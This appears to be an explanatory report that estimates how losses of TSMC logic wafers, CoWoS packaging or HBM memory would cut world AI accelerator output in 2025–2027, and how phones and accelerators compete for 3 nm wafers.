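# How chip supply shocks would affect the world's AI compute

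## How AI accelerators are made and how compute is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI companies link thousands of accelerators in data centres to train a model, then use more of them to run the finished model for users, which the industry calls inference. Compute is the arithmetic capacity these chips provide. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more accelerators than they can buy.

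According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's accelerators, whoever designs or uses them. Most of its plants are in Taiwan. Three other firms supply most of the memory. The main exception to this supply chain is the Ascend line of the Chinese company Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of the chips in 2025. Ascend chips are made through a separate chain because US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC.

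A supply shock is a sudden loss of part of this chain, caused by war, a blockade, an export ban or a shortage of a material the factories need. The resulting shortfall in compute depends on which step fails, how many part-finished accelerators have already passed that step, and how many finished ones are already in use.

### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design accelerators but do not manufacture them. Designing a new chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and produces a set of files that describe the physical layout of the circuit. The designer sends these files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

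The foundry starts from a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away material where the pattern leaves gaps. They repeat this over hundreds of steps, with other treatments in between, until the transistors and the metal wiring above them are complete. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Foundries name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Leading-edge wafers are those made with processes at about 5 nm and below, which all current frontier accelerators use.

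One such wafer holds dozens of usable logic dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. In the *Methodology* of its data on chip components, Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of dies pass testing on advanced processes. The share falls as dies get larger, which is a disadvantage for accelerators because their dies are very large. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks.

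SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron meanwhile make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC. They stack memory dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, so that the stack can feed data to the logic die fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and each generation of accelerators carries more of it. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has 80 GB, and its B300, from 2025, has 288 GB.

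TSMC then joins the pieces in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer whose short, dense wiring connects them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026), so a designer who loses CoWoS capacity cannot send the same parts to an ordinary packaging house. The memory must be available before packaging begins. When a package fails, the plant discards the good logic dies and memory inside it.

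Epoch AI turns these facts into a rule for how many wafers a batch of accelerators uses up:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Suppose a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work, 97% of packages survive, and each accelerator needs one die. The wafer then yields about 41 accelerators, so 100,000 accelerators take about 2,450 wafers, and each lost wafer means about 41 fewer accelerators. With two such dies in each package, as in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each accelerator takes twice as many wafers. Epoch AI uses the same kind of calculation for CoWoS, with packages per wafer in place of dies per wafer.

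After final assembly and test, the accelerator is ready for sale, but it can't be used until it is mounted in a server with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72 that function as one system. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, while firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate data on chip sales includes a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own ready-built H100 servers brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue. The data centre operator then installs the racks and connects them to power. This last stage has no typical length because it depends on the building and the electricity supply, and accelerators can sit in a warehouse if either is lacking.

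### How long the steps take

Epoch AI needed to know when each accelerator used up its inputs, so it worked back from the date of sale.

| Input | The moment that Epoch AI dates | Weeks before sale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | TSMC finishes the wafer and ships it | 10 | 8–14 |
| HBM | The memory joins a package | 8 | 8–16 |
| CoWoS packaging | The dies enter the packaging line | 8 | 6–10 |

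The first figure is consistent with the stages it covers. Wafer testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more, for a total of nine to twelve weeks.

In a separate analysis of supply constraints, Epoch AI puts logic fabrication roughly 16 weeks before shipment, rather than 10. Most of the gap probably arises because the two figures count from different moments. The 10-week lag starts when the wafer is complete, because Epoch AI estimates the world's wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC reports on wafers shipped. The 16-week lag counts from fabrication in general, which takes many weeks, so it may start while the wafer is still in the plant. This may not explain the whole gap, because the 16-week calculation also uses TSMC's revenue, which would imply counting from completion too. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the components data also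 uses a third value, 12 weeks. All three figures are modelling assumptions drawn from public industry sources, and nobody outside the companies has measured the lags directly.

How long accelerator sales can continue after a supply shock depends on the kind of shock. If a fab (a wafer factory) suddenly shuts down, the half-processed wafers inside it are stuck or spoiled, and only the completed ones can still become accelerators. Those are enough for about 10 more weeks of sales. If the fab keeps running but can't get new wafers, it can finish those already in process, so sales continue for longer.

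Because of the lag, sales reports for the first quarter after a shock would look almost normal. If TSMC completed no more wafers from the first day of a quarter, sales would hold up for the first 10 of the quarter's 13 weeks, and about 23% of that quarter's sales would be lost. The next quarter would lose everything that existing inventories could not replace.

That calculation assumes that the packaging lines keep working, but a shock to Taiwan might well stop them too. The pipeline consists of all the dies, memory, packages and finished accelerators that have not yet been installed, and a packaging stoppage would affect each of these differently. Finished accelerators would only need to be shipped. Packages on the line would need a working plant, and bare logic dies would also need HBM and free packaging capacity. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of Nvidia's unfinished units (range 55% to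 82%) have already entered packaging, because a chip spends more than two-thirds of the time before it is finished there.

### Who controls each step

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of suppliers' squared market shares multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on supply-chain chokepoints, Akimitsu (2026) compiled the index for most layers of the AI industry, using 2025 market data for packaging and memory. EUV machines score 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 based on TSMC's 90% share, which is a lower bound because it leaves out the small suppliers that hold the rest.

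HBM scores 4,174 on the concentration index. The largest of the three makers holds about 57% of the market, which implies shares of about 22% and 21% for the other two. The market is less concentrated than packaging, but if the leader's supply were lost, the other two could replace only a fraction of it unless they had idle lines. Two of the three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so a shock confined to Taiwan would spare their plants in South Korea but remove the main destination for their HBM.

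The common figures for leading-edge logic measure different things. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC, counting its plants everywhere, has 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. It warns that the analysts' 90% figure it starts from may include the older 7 nm process. Akimitsu gives 92% for Taiwan as a country, a figure from a 2021 report by Khan and colleagues. TSMC has since invested heavily in fabs in Arizona, so losing Taiwan would remove somewhat less than all of TSMC's capacity. Recent figures that separate TSMC's share from Taiwan's by process generation are scarce, and the 92% should not be treated as current.

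Akimitsu also distinguishes two risks from an input with concentrated supply, a price rise and a shortage. A price rise increases the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal that China produces almost alone, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise would have little effect, but a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it. HBM poses both risks because it is a large part of an accelerator's cost and the accelerator does not work without it.

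### Adding up different chips

Accelerators differ greatly in computing power, so compute is usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than in chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation is a step of arithmetic on numbers stored at low precision, now the common format for inference and for much training.) Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

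Another measure, Total Processing Performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI uses it to compare chips by price. Switching to this measure seldom changes how chips rank, because a chip's speed usually halves when the precision doubles. Uncertainty about how many chips the designers sold matters more than the choice of measure, since most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two.

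A more serious problem is that peak rates leave out memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 GB of HBM instead of 80 GB. The two count for about the same in H100e, but the H200 can hold larger models and longer conversations. The links between chips also matter, because a large model has to be spread over many accelerators that constantly exchange data. The software that schedules the work matters too, which is why the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis measure how fast real combinations of chips and software serve models, as *About InferenceX* explains.

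In research listed under Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the industry's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If that is right, H100e understates what a halt in production would take away, because the accelerators that would go unmade are the ones best suited to agentic inference. H100e could also mislead after a loss of HBM alone. Designers might respond by putting less memory on each accelerator, which would reduce the accelerators' usefulness more than their H100e total.

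### Stock, new supply and the path of a shock

The installed stock is all the working accelerators in data centres at a given time, measured in H100e. New supply is what arrives during a period, and attrition is what fails or goes out of service. One line of bookkeeping connects them:

next year's stock = this year's stock − attrition + new supply

If the stock of compute is 100 units, yearly attrition is 5% and new supply is 100 units (round numbers, to keep the arithmetic simple), next year's stock is 195. If a shock removes half of the new supply, the stock still grows to 145, about a quarter below the level without the shock. If it removes all of the new supply, the stock falls to 95, just under half of that level. A supply shock leaves nearly all existing compute in place but reduces growth, which is most of what buyers had planned on in an industry growing this fast.

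Published totals do not match this identity exactly. Epoch AI counts all accelerators that the designers have delivered, whether or not they are online, and does not subtract retirements. When it introduced its *AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the cumulative total was more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI ignores retirements because recent sales far exceed the few old chips that drop out. This is reasonable in normal times but not when new supply stops, because retirements are then the only thing that changes the stock.

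A shock reaches the identity in stages. It begins with a lost input, and the lost accelerators follow from whichever input is then scarcest relative to need:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packages that CoWoS lines can complete)

The scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be made. Losing 30% of it cuts output by 30%, while losing 30% of an input in surplus may not cut output at all. Buyers can sometimes make up a shortfall by taking supply from other industries. This is much easier for logic wafers, which also go into phones and PCs, than for HBM or CoWoS, almost all of which already goes to AI. Any remaining loss reduces the supply of new accelerators after a lag of two months or more, and the total stock then grows more slowly.

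A chip supply shock reaches users last. Providers with too little compute can raise prices, ration access or move people to smaller and cheaper models. Epoch AI expects rapid efficiency gains to soften the effect of moving to smaller models, since new small models soon match today's best. Where finished accelerators are already waiting for electricity, a few months of lost production would not affect those data centres until the waiting chips had been powered up.

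## The 2025 packaging and memory limit: which lost input cuts output most

Losing 30% of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 would have cut that year's accelerator output by roughly a fifth. Losing 30% of the world's leading-edge wafers might not have cut it at all, because AI already used a smaller share of the wafers than of the packaging capacity.

In a March 2026 analysis of bottlenecks in AI chip production, listed in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm). A fuller dataset followed in the spring, and Epoch AI now puts the shares at about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

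Epoch AI's estimate of AI's share of logic wafers fell from 12% to 10% mostly because its estimate of world supply rose. It first compared AI's use with a supply of 3.2–3.5 million wafers, and 12% of that is about 400,000. Its later quarterly figures add up to 3.8 million wafers for 2025, and 10% of that is about 380,000.

### How Epoch AI built the estimate

No company publishes the number of wafers its accelerators use, so Epoch AI estimates it from financial data. It mostly divides a designer's accelerator revenue by an estimated selling price to get the number of chips sold each quarter. It then adds chips that used components but do not appear in sales. Nvidia and AMD hold large inventories, which they report in dollars at manufacturing cost, and Epoch AI converts these figures into chips using an estimated manufacturing cost per chip.

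It also adds chips that US export controls left unsold. After the US restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. At Epoch AI's estimated unit cost, that comes to 600,000–700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same number, which is some evidence that the cost estimates are sound.

Epoch AI then uses a bill of materials for each chip, listing its die sizes, gigabytes of HBM and interposer size, to convert chips into inputs. It does this with its wafer rule and equivalent rules for packaging and memory. It assigns each input to the period when the plant used it and divides by world supply in that period, which it has to estimate differently for each input.

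| Input | Starting point for world supply | Supply behind the 2025 accelerators (first estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | TSMC's revenue from these processes ÷ estimated wafer price, scaled up for other foundries | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
| HBM | Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025 | About $31.6 billion |
| CoWoS | Analysts' reports of monthly capacity at each year-end, joined by a straight line | 580,000–625,000 wafers |

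Nearly every number in this chain is a guess within a range, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain number from its range and calculates the shares. The spring dataset rests on 10,000 runs, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The median run is the estimate, and the middle 90% of runs form the uncertainty interval. In the March analysis, Epoch AI drew each number independently. If several guesses are wrong in the same direction, which could easily happen when they come from the same few analysts, the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

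Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. The market research firm TrendForce estimates the four designers' combined share of HBM in 2025 at 95%, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. SemiAnalysis counted 4–12% fewer TSMC 3 nm wafers than Epoch AI in each quarter of 2025, possibly because Epoch AI uses one fixed price per wafer while the actual average price varies with the mix of customers.

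Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, so the share it reports may not match the share of gigabytes. It also leaves out accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and others, so AI's true share of each input is somewhat higher than the four designers' share. Epoch AI thinks the remaining 13% of CoWoS was a mix of AI demand it could not attribute and capacity that sat idle while TSMC was adding lines.

### From shares to lost accelerators

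In symbols, the smallest-ratio rule, by which the scarcest input limits accelerator output, is:

output = min(L ÷ l, H ÷ h, P ÷ p)

L, H and P are the amounts of logic wafers, HBM and packaging capacity that accelerator makers can get in a period. The lowercase letters are the amounts of each needed to make one working accelerator, including what plants scrap during production.

Accelerators used about 90% of the world's packaging in 2025 and the same share of its HBM. The full supply of either would have been enough for 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 times, as many accelerators. They used 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers, so the full supply of those would have been enough for 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3 times, as many.

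Now let a shock remove a fraction x of an input, and let s be the share of that input that went into accelerators before the shock. The world still has 1 − x of its old supply. If accelerators are first in the queue for it, that is enough to make (1 − x) ÷ s times the old output. When this number is 1 or more, nothing is lost. Otherwise the shortfall is the difference, so:

fall in output = max(0, 1 − (1 − x) ÷ s)

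Output starts to fall once the loss x exceeds 1 − s, the share of the input that went to other users. If the shock instead cuts every user's supply by the same fraction x, accelerator output also falls by x, whatever the value of s.

Epoch AI does not model shocks, so these results are calculated from its shares. A 30% loss of packaging cuts output by 22%, to 78% of its old level (0.7 ÷ 0.9). A 30% loss of logic wafers leaves enough for nearly six times the old output, and logic does not limit output until about 88% of the wafers are gone. A 90% loss of packaging cuts output by 89%, while the same loss of logic wafers cuts it by 17%.

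The order in which customers are served matters far more for logic than for packaging. Depending on that order, a 30% loss of packaging cuts accelerator output by 22% to 30%, while a 30% loss of logic cuts it by 0% to 30%. The 0% figure assumes that accelerator makers can take wafers from phones and PCs.

When a shock cuts several inputs, the scarcest one limits output, so the effects of the losses do not add together. If a shock removes 30% of packaging and 30% of HBM, output falls by 22%, the same as for either loss alone. Losing half of the packaging would cut output by 44% and losing 95% of the logic wafers would cut it by 58%, so losing both would cut it by 58%.

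When the loss of logic is very large, small differences in s, AI's share of supply, change the result a lot. With a share of 12%, a 90% loss of wafers cuts output by 17%, but with the revised share of 10%, it doesn't cut output. The packaging result is less sensitive to s. With the revised share of 87%, a 30% loss of packaging cuts output by 20%, and if AI used every CoWoS line in the world, the same loss would cut output by 30%.

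### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every surviving unit of an input as a perfect replacement for a lost one, which is least accurate for logic. Foundries other than TSMC make roughly 10% of the wafers in Epoch AI's figure for world supply. If a 90% loss removed all of TSMC's output, only those wafers would remain. The formula would give a fall of 17% at most, but production of nearly all accelerators would stop, because they are designed for TSMC's processes and a new design takes a year or longer. The low figures for logic hold only when the surviving fabs can make the same dies.

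The surviving fabs also need to run the right process. Most 2025 accelerators used the 5 nm family, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and Amazon's Trainium2. If all 380,000 AI wafers came from that family, they made up about 16% of its world output, and logic wafers would start to limit accelerator output after a loss of 84% instead of 90%. This made little difference in 2025, but it matters much more for accelerators that need 3 nm.

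Memory has a similar problem. According to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, HBM is a custom part that must be certified for each generation of accelerator, and Nvidia decides which suppliers to certify and when. Losing the largest HBM maker, which has 57% of the market, would cut accelerator output by 52% according to the formula, provided that the other two makers' memory fits every accelerator. If only the largest maker were certified for an accelerator, production of that accelerator would stop, even if other makers had memory to sell.

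Designers can also put less memory on each chip, which lowers the amount h that one accelerator needs. A Blackwell package holds eight HBM stacks, so the 288 GB on a B300 is 36 GB per stack. With six stacks it would have 216 GB, still more than the H200's 141 GB. If every designer cut memory by a quarter, a 30% loss of HBM would not reduce the number of accelerators, since 0.78 ÷ 0.75 is just above 1. Each accelerator would be weaker, though. Each stack has its own connection to the logic dies, so removing a quarter of the stacks also removes a quarter of the memory bandwidth. The changed package would also need testing before it could ship.

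Packaging defects increase the amount needed of all three inputs. Epoch AI puts the yield of TSMC's mature CoWoS lines at 95–99%. If a replacement line starts at 85%, against 97% at TSMC, making 100 working accelerators takes 118 sets of dies and memory instead of 103. If HBM is the scarce input, the lower yield alone reduces output by 12%. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025 and packaging only 15%, so designers have good reason to avoid an unproven packaging line, even a cheap one.

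The formula also pools each input across all designers, so it underestimates the loss when companies hold mismatched stocks. One company may have spare memory while another has spare wafers, and neither can turn its surplus into accelerators unless they trade. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* cites TrendForce's view that Nvidia spotted the shortages early and secured wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM ahead of others, while companies such as Google were slower to secure critical components.

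### Substitutes for TSMC's packaging

Lost packaging capacity reduces accelerator output almost directly, so the options outside TSMC matter a great deal. The most frequently mentioned is Intel's EMIB-T, which connects chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate (the board on which the package is built) instead of a full interposer. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports Taiwanese analysts' estimates that Intel could package the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. TSMC's target for 2027 is 200,000 or more a month, so Intel could replace 7–10% of that if its lines were otherwise empty. They probably won't be, because demand that TSMC cannot meet is already moving to other suppliers. EMIB-T is best suited to custom chips such as Google's and Amazon's.

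The assembly companies Amkor and ASE are also getting more orders from customers who cannot find room at TSMC. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes the same overflow reaching other foundries and testing firms. This overflow helps in a mild shortage, but it may also use up much of the spare capacity outside TSMC before any shock arrives.

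Adding suppliers takes a long time. In October 2026 the American foundry GlobalFoundries agreed to make interposers for TSMC's CoWoS. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, production will increase in the first half of 2028, at least 15 months after the contract. Interposers are only one part of a package, so TSMC or another company still has to do the assembly.

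Samsung and Intel both run foundries and could in principle offer wafers and packaging together. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* argues that customers now want a supplier to handle every step to a working product, including memory integration and qualification. A rival with spare packaging capacity would still have to show that it can handle the other steps.

Package size is another obstacle. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company was mass-producing packages five times the area a lithography machine can pattern in one exposure, and that he believed nobody else could (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Wei has an interest in saying so. He also conceded that rivals' offers are competitive on some cost terms (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026).

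### How the limit moved in 2026

At first, packaging was the tightest input. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines quickly, and the share fell to 83–86% for the rest of the year.

The designers' share of HBM rose instead, from 64–68% through 2024 to 97% by the last quarter of 2025. New accelerators carried more memory, and US export restrictions from December 2024 removed most Chinese buyers. The restrictions freed up memory for American designers but also removed other users whose supply could have absorbed part of a shock.

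CoWoS capacity has kept growing, though nobody outside TSMC knows exactly how fast, because the company does not publish it.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' figures used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' figures used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' figures used by Epoch AI |
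| 2026 | Over 106,000 | Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Taiwanese press, in TecnoAndroid |
| 2027 | 227,000 | Target reported in Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese press, in TecnoAndroid |

The two figures for 2026 may describe the same expansion. A steady rise from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026 averages 100,000 over the year, close to 106,000. The 2027 figures are harder to reconcile because Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 200,000.

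Adding lines has not ended the shortage. TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though it has not confirmed this, and some of its equipment now takes eight months to arrive. Testing is slowing output too. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, could take seven times as long. Test equipment is becoming a fourth input in the smallest-ratio rule.

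The larger change in 2026 was in logic. Epoch AI called logic a softer constraint in 2025 because AI designers could outbid other customers for wafers, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. Then newer accelerators moved to 3 nm. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will reach 86% in 2027. SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some steps to other fabs to make more wafers.

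The 60% counts only 3 nm wafers, whereas Epoch AI's 10–12% covers 3 nm and 5 nm together. A rough conversion makes them comparable:

- *3 nm:* in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, Sohail (2026) reports output of up to 175,000 wafers a month, or 525,000 a quarter. AI's 60% of that is 315,000.
- *5 nm:* according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, and 5 nm brought in 28% of its wafer revenue. If wafers make up about 85% of all revenue and a 5 nm wafer sells for Epoch AI's middle price of $17,500, that is about 635,000 wafers.

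AI's 3 nm wafers alone then make up 27% of TSMC's output at the two processes and about a quarter of the world's, at least double the 2025 share. Including the 5 nm wafers used in Blackwell would raise the share, though SemiAnalysis may count some chips other than accelerators as AI.

It is hard to say which of the three inputs now limits output. Epoch AI expected in May that the memory shortage would last through 2027, with all three HBM makers effectively sold out. Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) that by September TSMC was short of both 3 nm wafers and CoWoS capacity. The limiting input may also differ between chip designers.

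### The examples with newer shares

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* ended at the last quarter of 2025, so the newest shares for CoWoS and HBM are a year older than the one for logic. The table assumes that accelerators are supplied before other uses. If every user instead lost the same fraction of an input, accelerator output would fall by that fraction.

| Input and period | AI share | Loss at which output starts to fall | Fall after 30% loss | After 50% loss | After 90% loss |
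|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS or HBM, 2025 | 90% | 10% | 22% | 44% | 89% |
| Logic at 3–5 nm, 2025 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| CoWoS, late 2025 | 84% | 16% | 17% | 40% | 88% |
| HBM, late 2025 | 97% | 3% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| 3 nm logic, 2026 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 3 nm logic, 2027 (projected) | 86% | 14% | 19% | 42% | 88% |

HBM is still the input whose loss would cut output most, and the spare supply it had in 2025 was nearly gone by the end of that year. The effect of losing logic wafers changes most after 2025. In 2025 the world could have lost half of its leading-edge wafers without making fewer accelerators, provided that accelerators had priority for the rest. Losing half of the 3 nm wafers would cut output of the accelerators that need them by about a sixth in 2026 and by more than 40% in 2027. If 2025 accelerators are still in production at 5 nm, designers could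 make more of them to fill part of that gap, as long as memory and packaging were available.

The 2027 shares assume that TSMC's current expansion goes to plan. TSMC has moved volume production at its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027 and will add another 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. SemiAnalysis expects demand to exceed TSMC's capacity for at least two years.

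## Phones and PCs against accelerators: the contest for wafers in 2026

If TSMC had moved a tenth of its 3 nm phone wafers to accelerators in 2026, AI's supply of 3 nm wafers would have grown by only about 4%. The earlier estimates of small losses from a logic shock depend on moving wafers to accelerators from phones, PCs and other products. Fewer of those wafers were available to move in 2026 than in 2025, and moving them takes months.

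### Who uses the leading-edge wafers

TSMC does not publish wafer numbers by customer, so analysts have to estimate the split. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 1.3 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.2 million at 5 nm in 2025. The four big accelerator designers used about 380,000 of them, mostly at 5 nm. Most of the 3 nm output went into consumer electronics. Apple used it for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for Android phones, and Intel for PCs.

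The split of 3 nm wafers between AI and other products changed in 2026. SemiAnalysis's figure of just under 60% for AI, in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, so the accelerators' own share is smaller. Chiam, Xie and Wang expect phones to use 437,000 wafers. TSMC will probably make between 1.6 million 3 nm wafers in the year (four times its output in the last quarter of 2025) and 2.1 million (the 175,000 a month reported for 2026). That gives phones 21–27% and leaves 13–19% for PC processors and everything else.

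No comparable split exists for 5 nm in 2026. Accelerators still use a lot of 5 nm capacity, because Nvidia is shipping more of its 5 nm-class Blackwell chips than of its 3 nm Rubin chips. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, and Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that it will convert more of its 5 nm fabs. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's revenue from 3 nm rose by about 70%, while its revenue from 5 nm barely changed.

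TSMC publishes the percentage of its revenue that comes from each type of product. The dollar amounts below are calculated from those percentages and its total revenue.

| Quarter | TSMC revenue | High-performance computing | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 57%, $18.9 billion | 30%, $9.9 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 61%, $21.9 billion | 26%, $9.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66%, $26.5 billion | 22%, $8.8 billion |
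| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68%, $31.8 billion | 21%, $9.8 billion |

Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by nine points in a year, but phone revenue hardly moved. AI took nearly all of TSMC's growth and little of the capacity phone makers were already buying. These figures may overstate AI's part in that growth, because the high-performance computing category also includes chips unrelated to AI, as Tom's Hardware notes. Phone makers could also be buying fewer wafers despite flat revenue, since the newest phones are moving to 2 nm, where each wafer costs more.

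Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projected that Nvidia would overtake Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2026, with 22% of TSMC's revenue to Apple's 18%. At 2 nm, phone and PC chips compete with accelerators for wafers almost from the start of production. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of TSMC's newest process will fall from nearly 100% at 3 nm to less than half at 2 nm.

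### What a phone wafer would yield

A phone processor is much smaller than an accelerator's logic die, so one wafer makes many more of them. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter in millimetres and A is the die's area in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies lost around the edge. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, so d is 294 mm.

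If a phone processor measures 100 mm² and an accelerator die 800 mm², close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one exposure, the formula gives 613 phone dies or 62 accelerator dies per wafer. If 85% of the phone dies work, the wafer supplies processors for about 520 phones. If 70% of the accelerator dies work, each package needs two working dies, and 97% of packages survive, the same wafer supplies about 21 accelerators. Each accelerator therefore displaces about 25 phones.

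Chiam and colleagues estimate far fewer accelerators. They calculate that a quarter of the phone wafers, about 109,000, would make roughly 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. A new chip often has low yields at first, and a Rubin system also needs processors and switches made at 3 nm, which would explain part of the difference, but the rest is unclear.

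A 10% diversion would release 43,700 wafers, enough for about 280,000 Rubins or 600,000 TPUs by the SemiAnalysis ratios. The simple die count would give about 900,000 two-die accelerators, best treated as an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v7 volume was about 310,000 in the first quarter of 2026, so 600,000 TPUs would equal roughly two quarters of volume at that rate.

AI already uses 1.0–1.3 million 3 nm wafers a year, so another 43,700 would increase its supply by about 4%. Even if phones gave up all their 3 nm wafers, AI's supply would rise by only 35–46%.

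These accelerators would also need memory and packaging. A Rubin has 288 GB of HBM, so 280,000 of them would need about 2% of the HBM that SemiAnalysis expects AI to use in 2026. That is a small share, but the HBM makers have effectively sold out. Packaging was the larger obstacle by the middle of the year. In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that the CoWoS limit was easing and that customers had other packaging options, but in July TSMC's C.C. Wei said that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). If he was right, dies from any phone wafers sent to accelerator designers that month would have had to wait for packaging.

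Accelerators also compete for wafers with the ordinary processors in AI data centres. Agents that run code and use software tools need more of these processors, and TSMC makes most of them on the same leading-edge processes. Wei said that TSMC works with customers to balance the supply of processors and accelerators, so some of the wafers no longer used for phones would probably go to processors.

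### Memory: a diversion already under way

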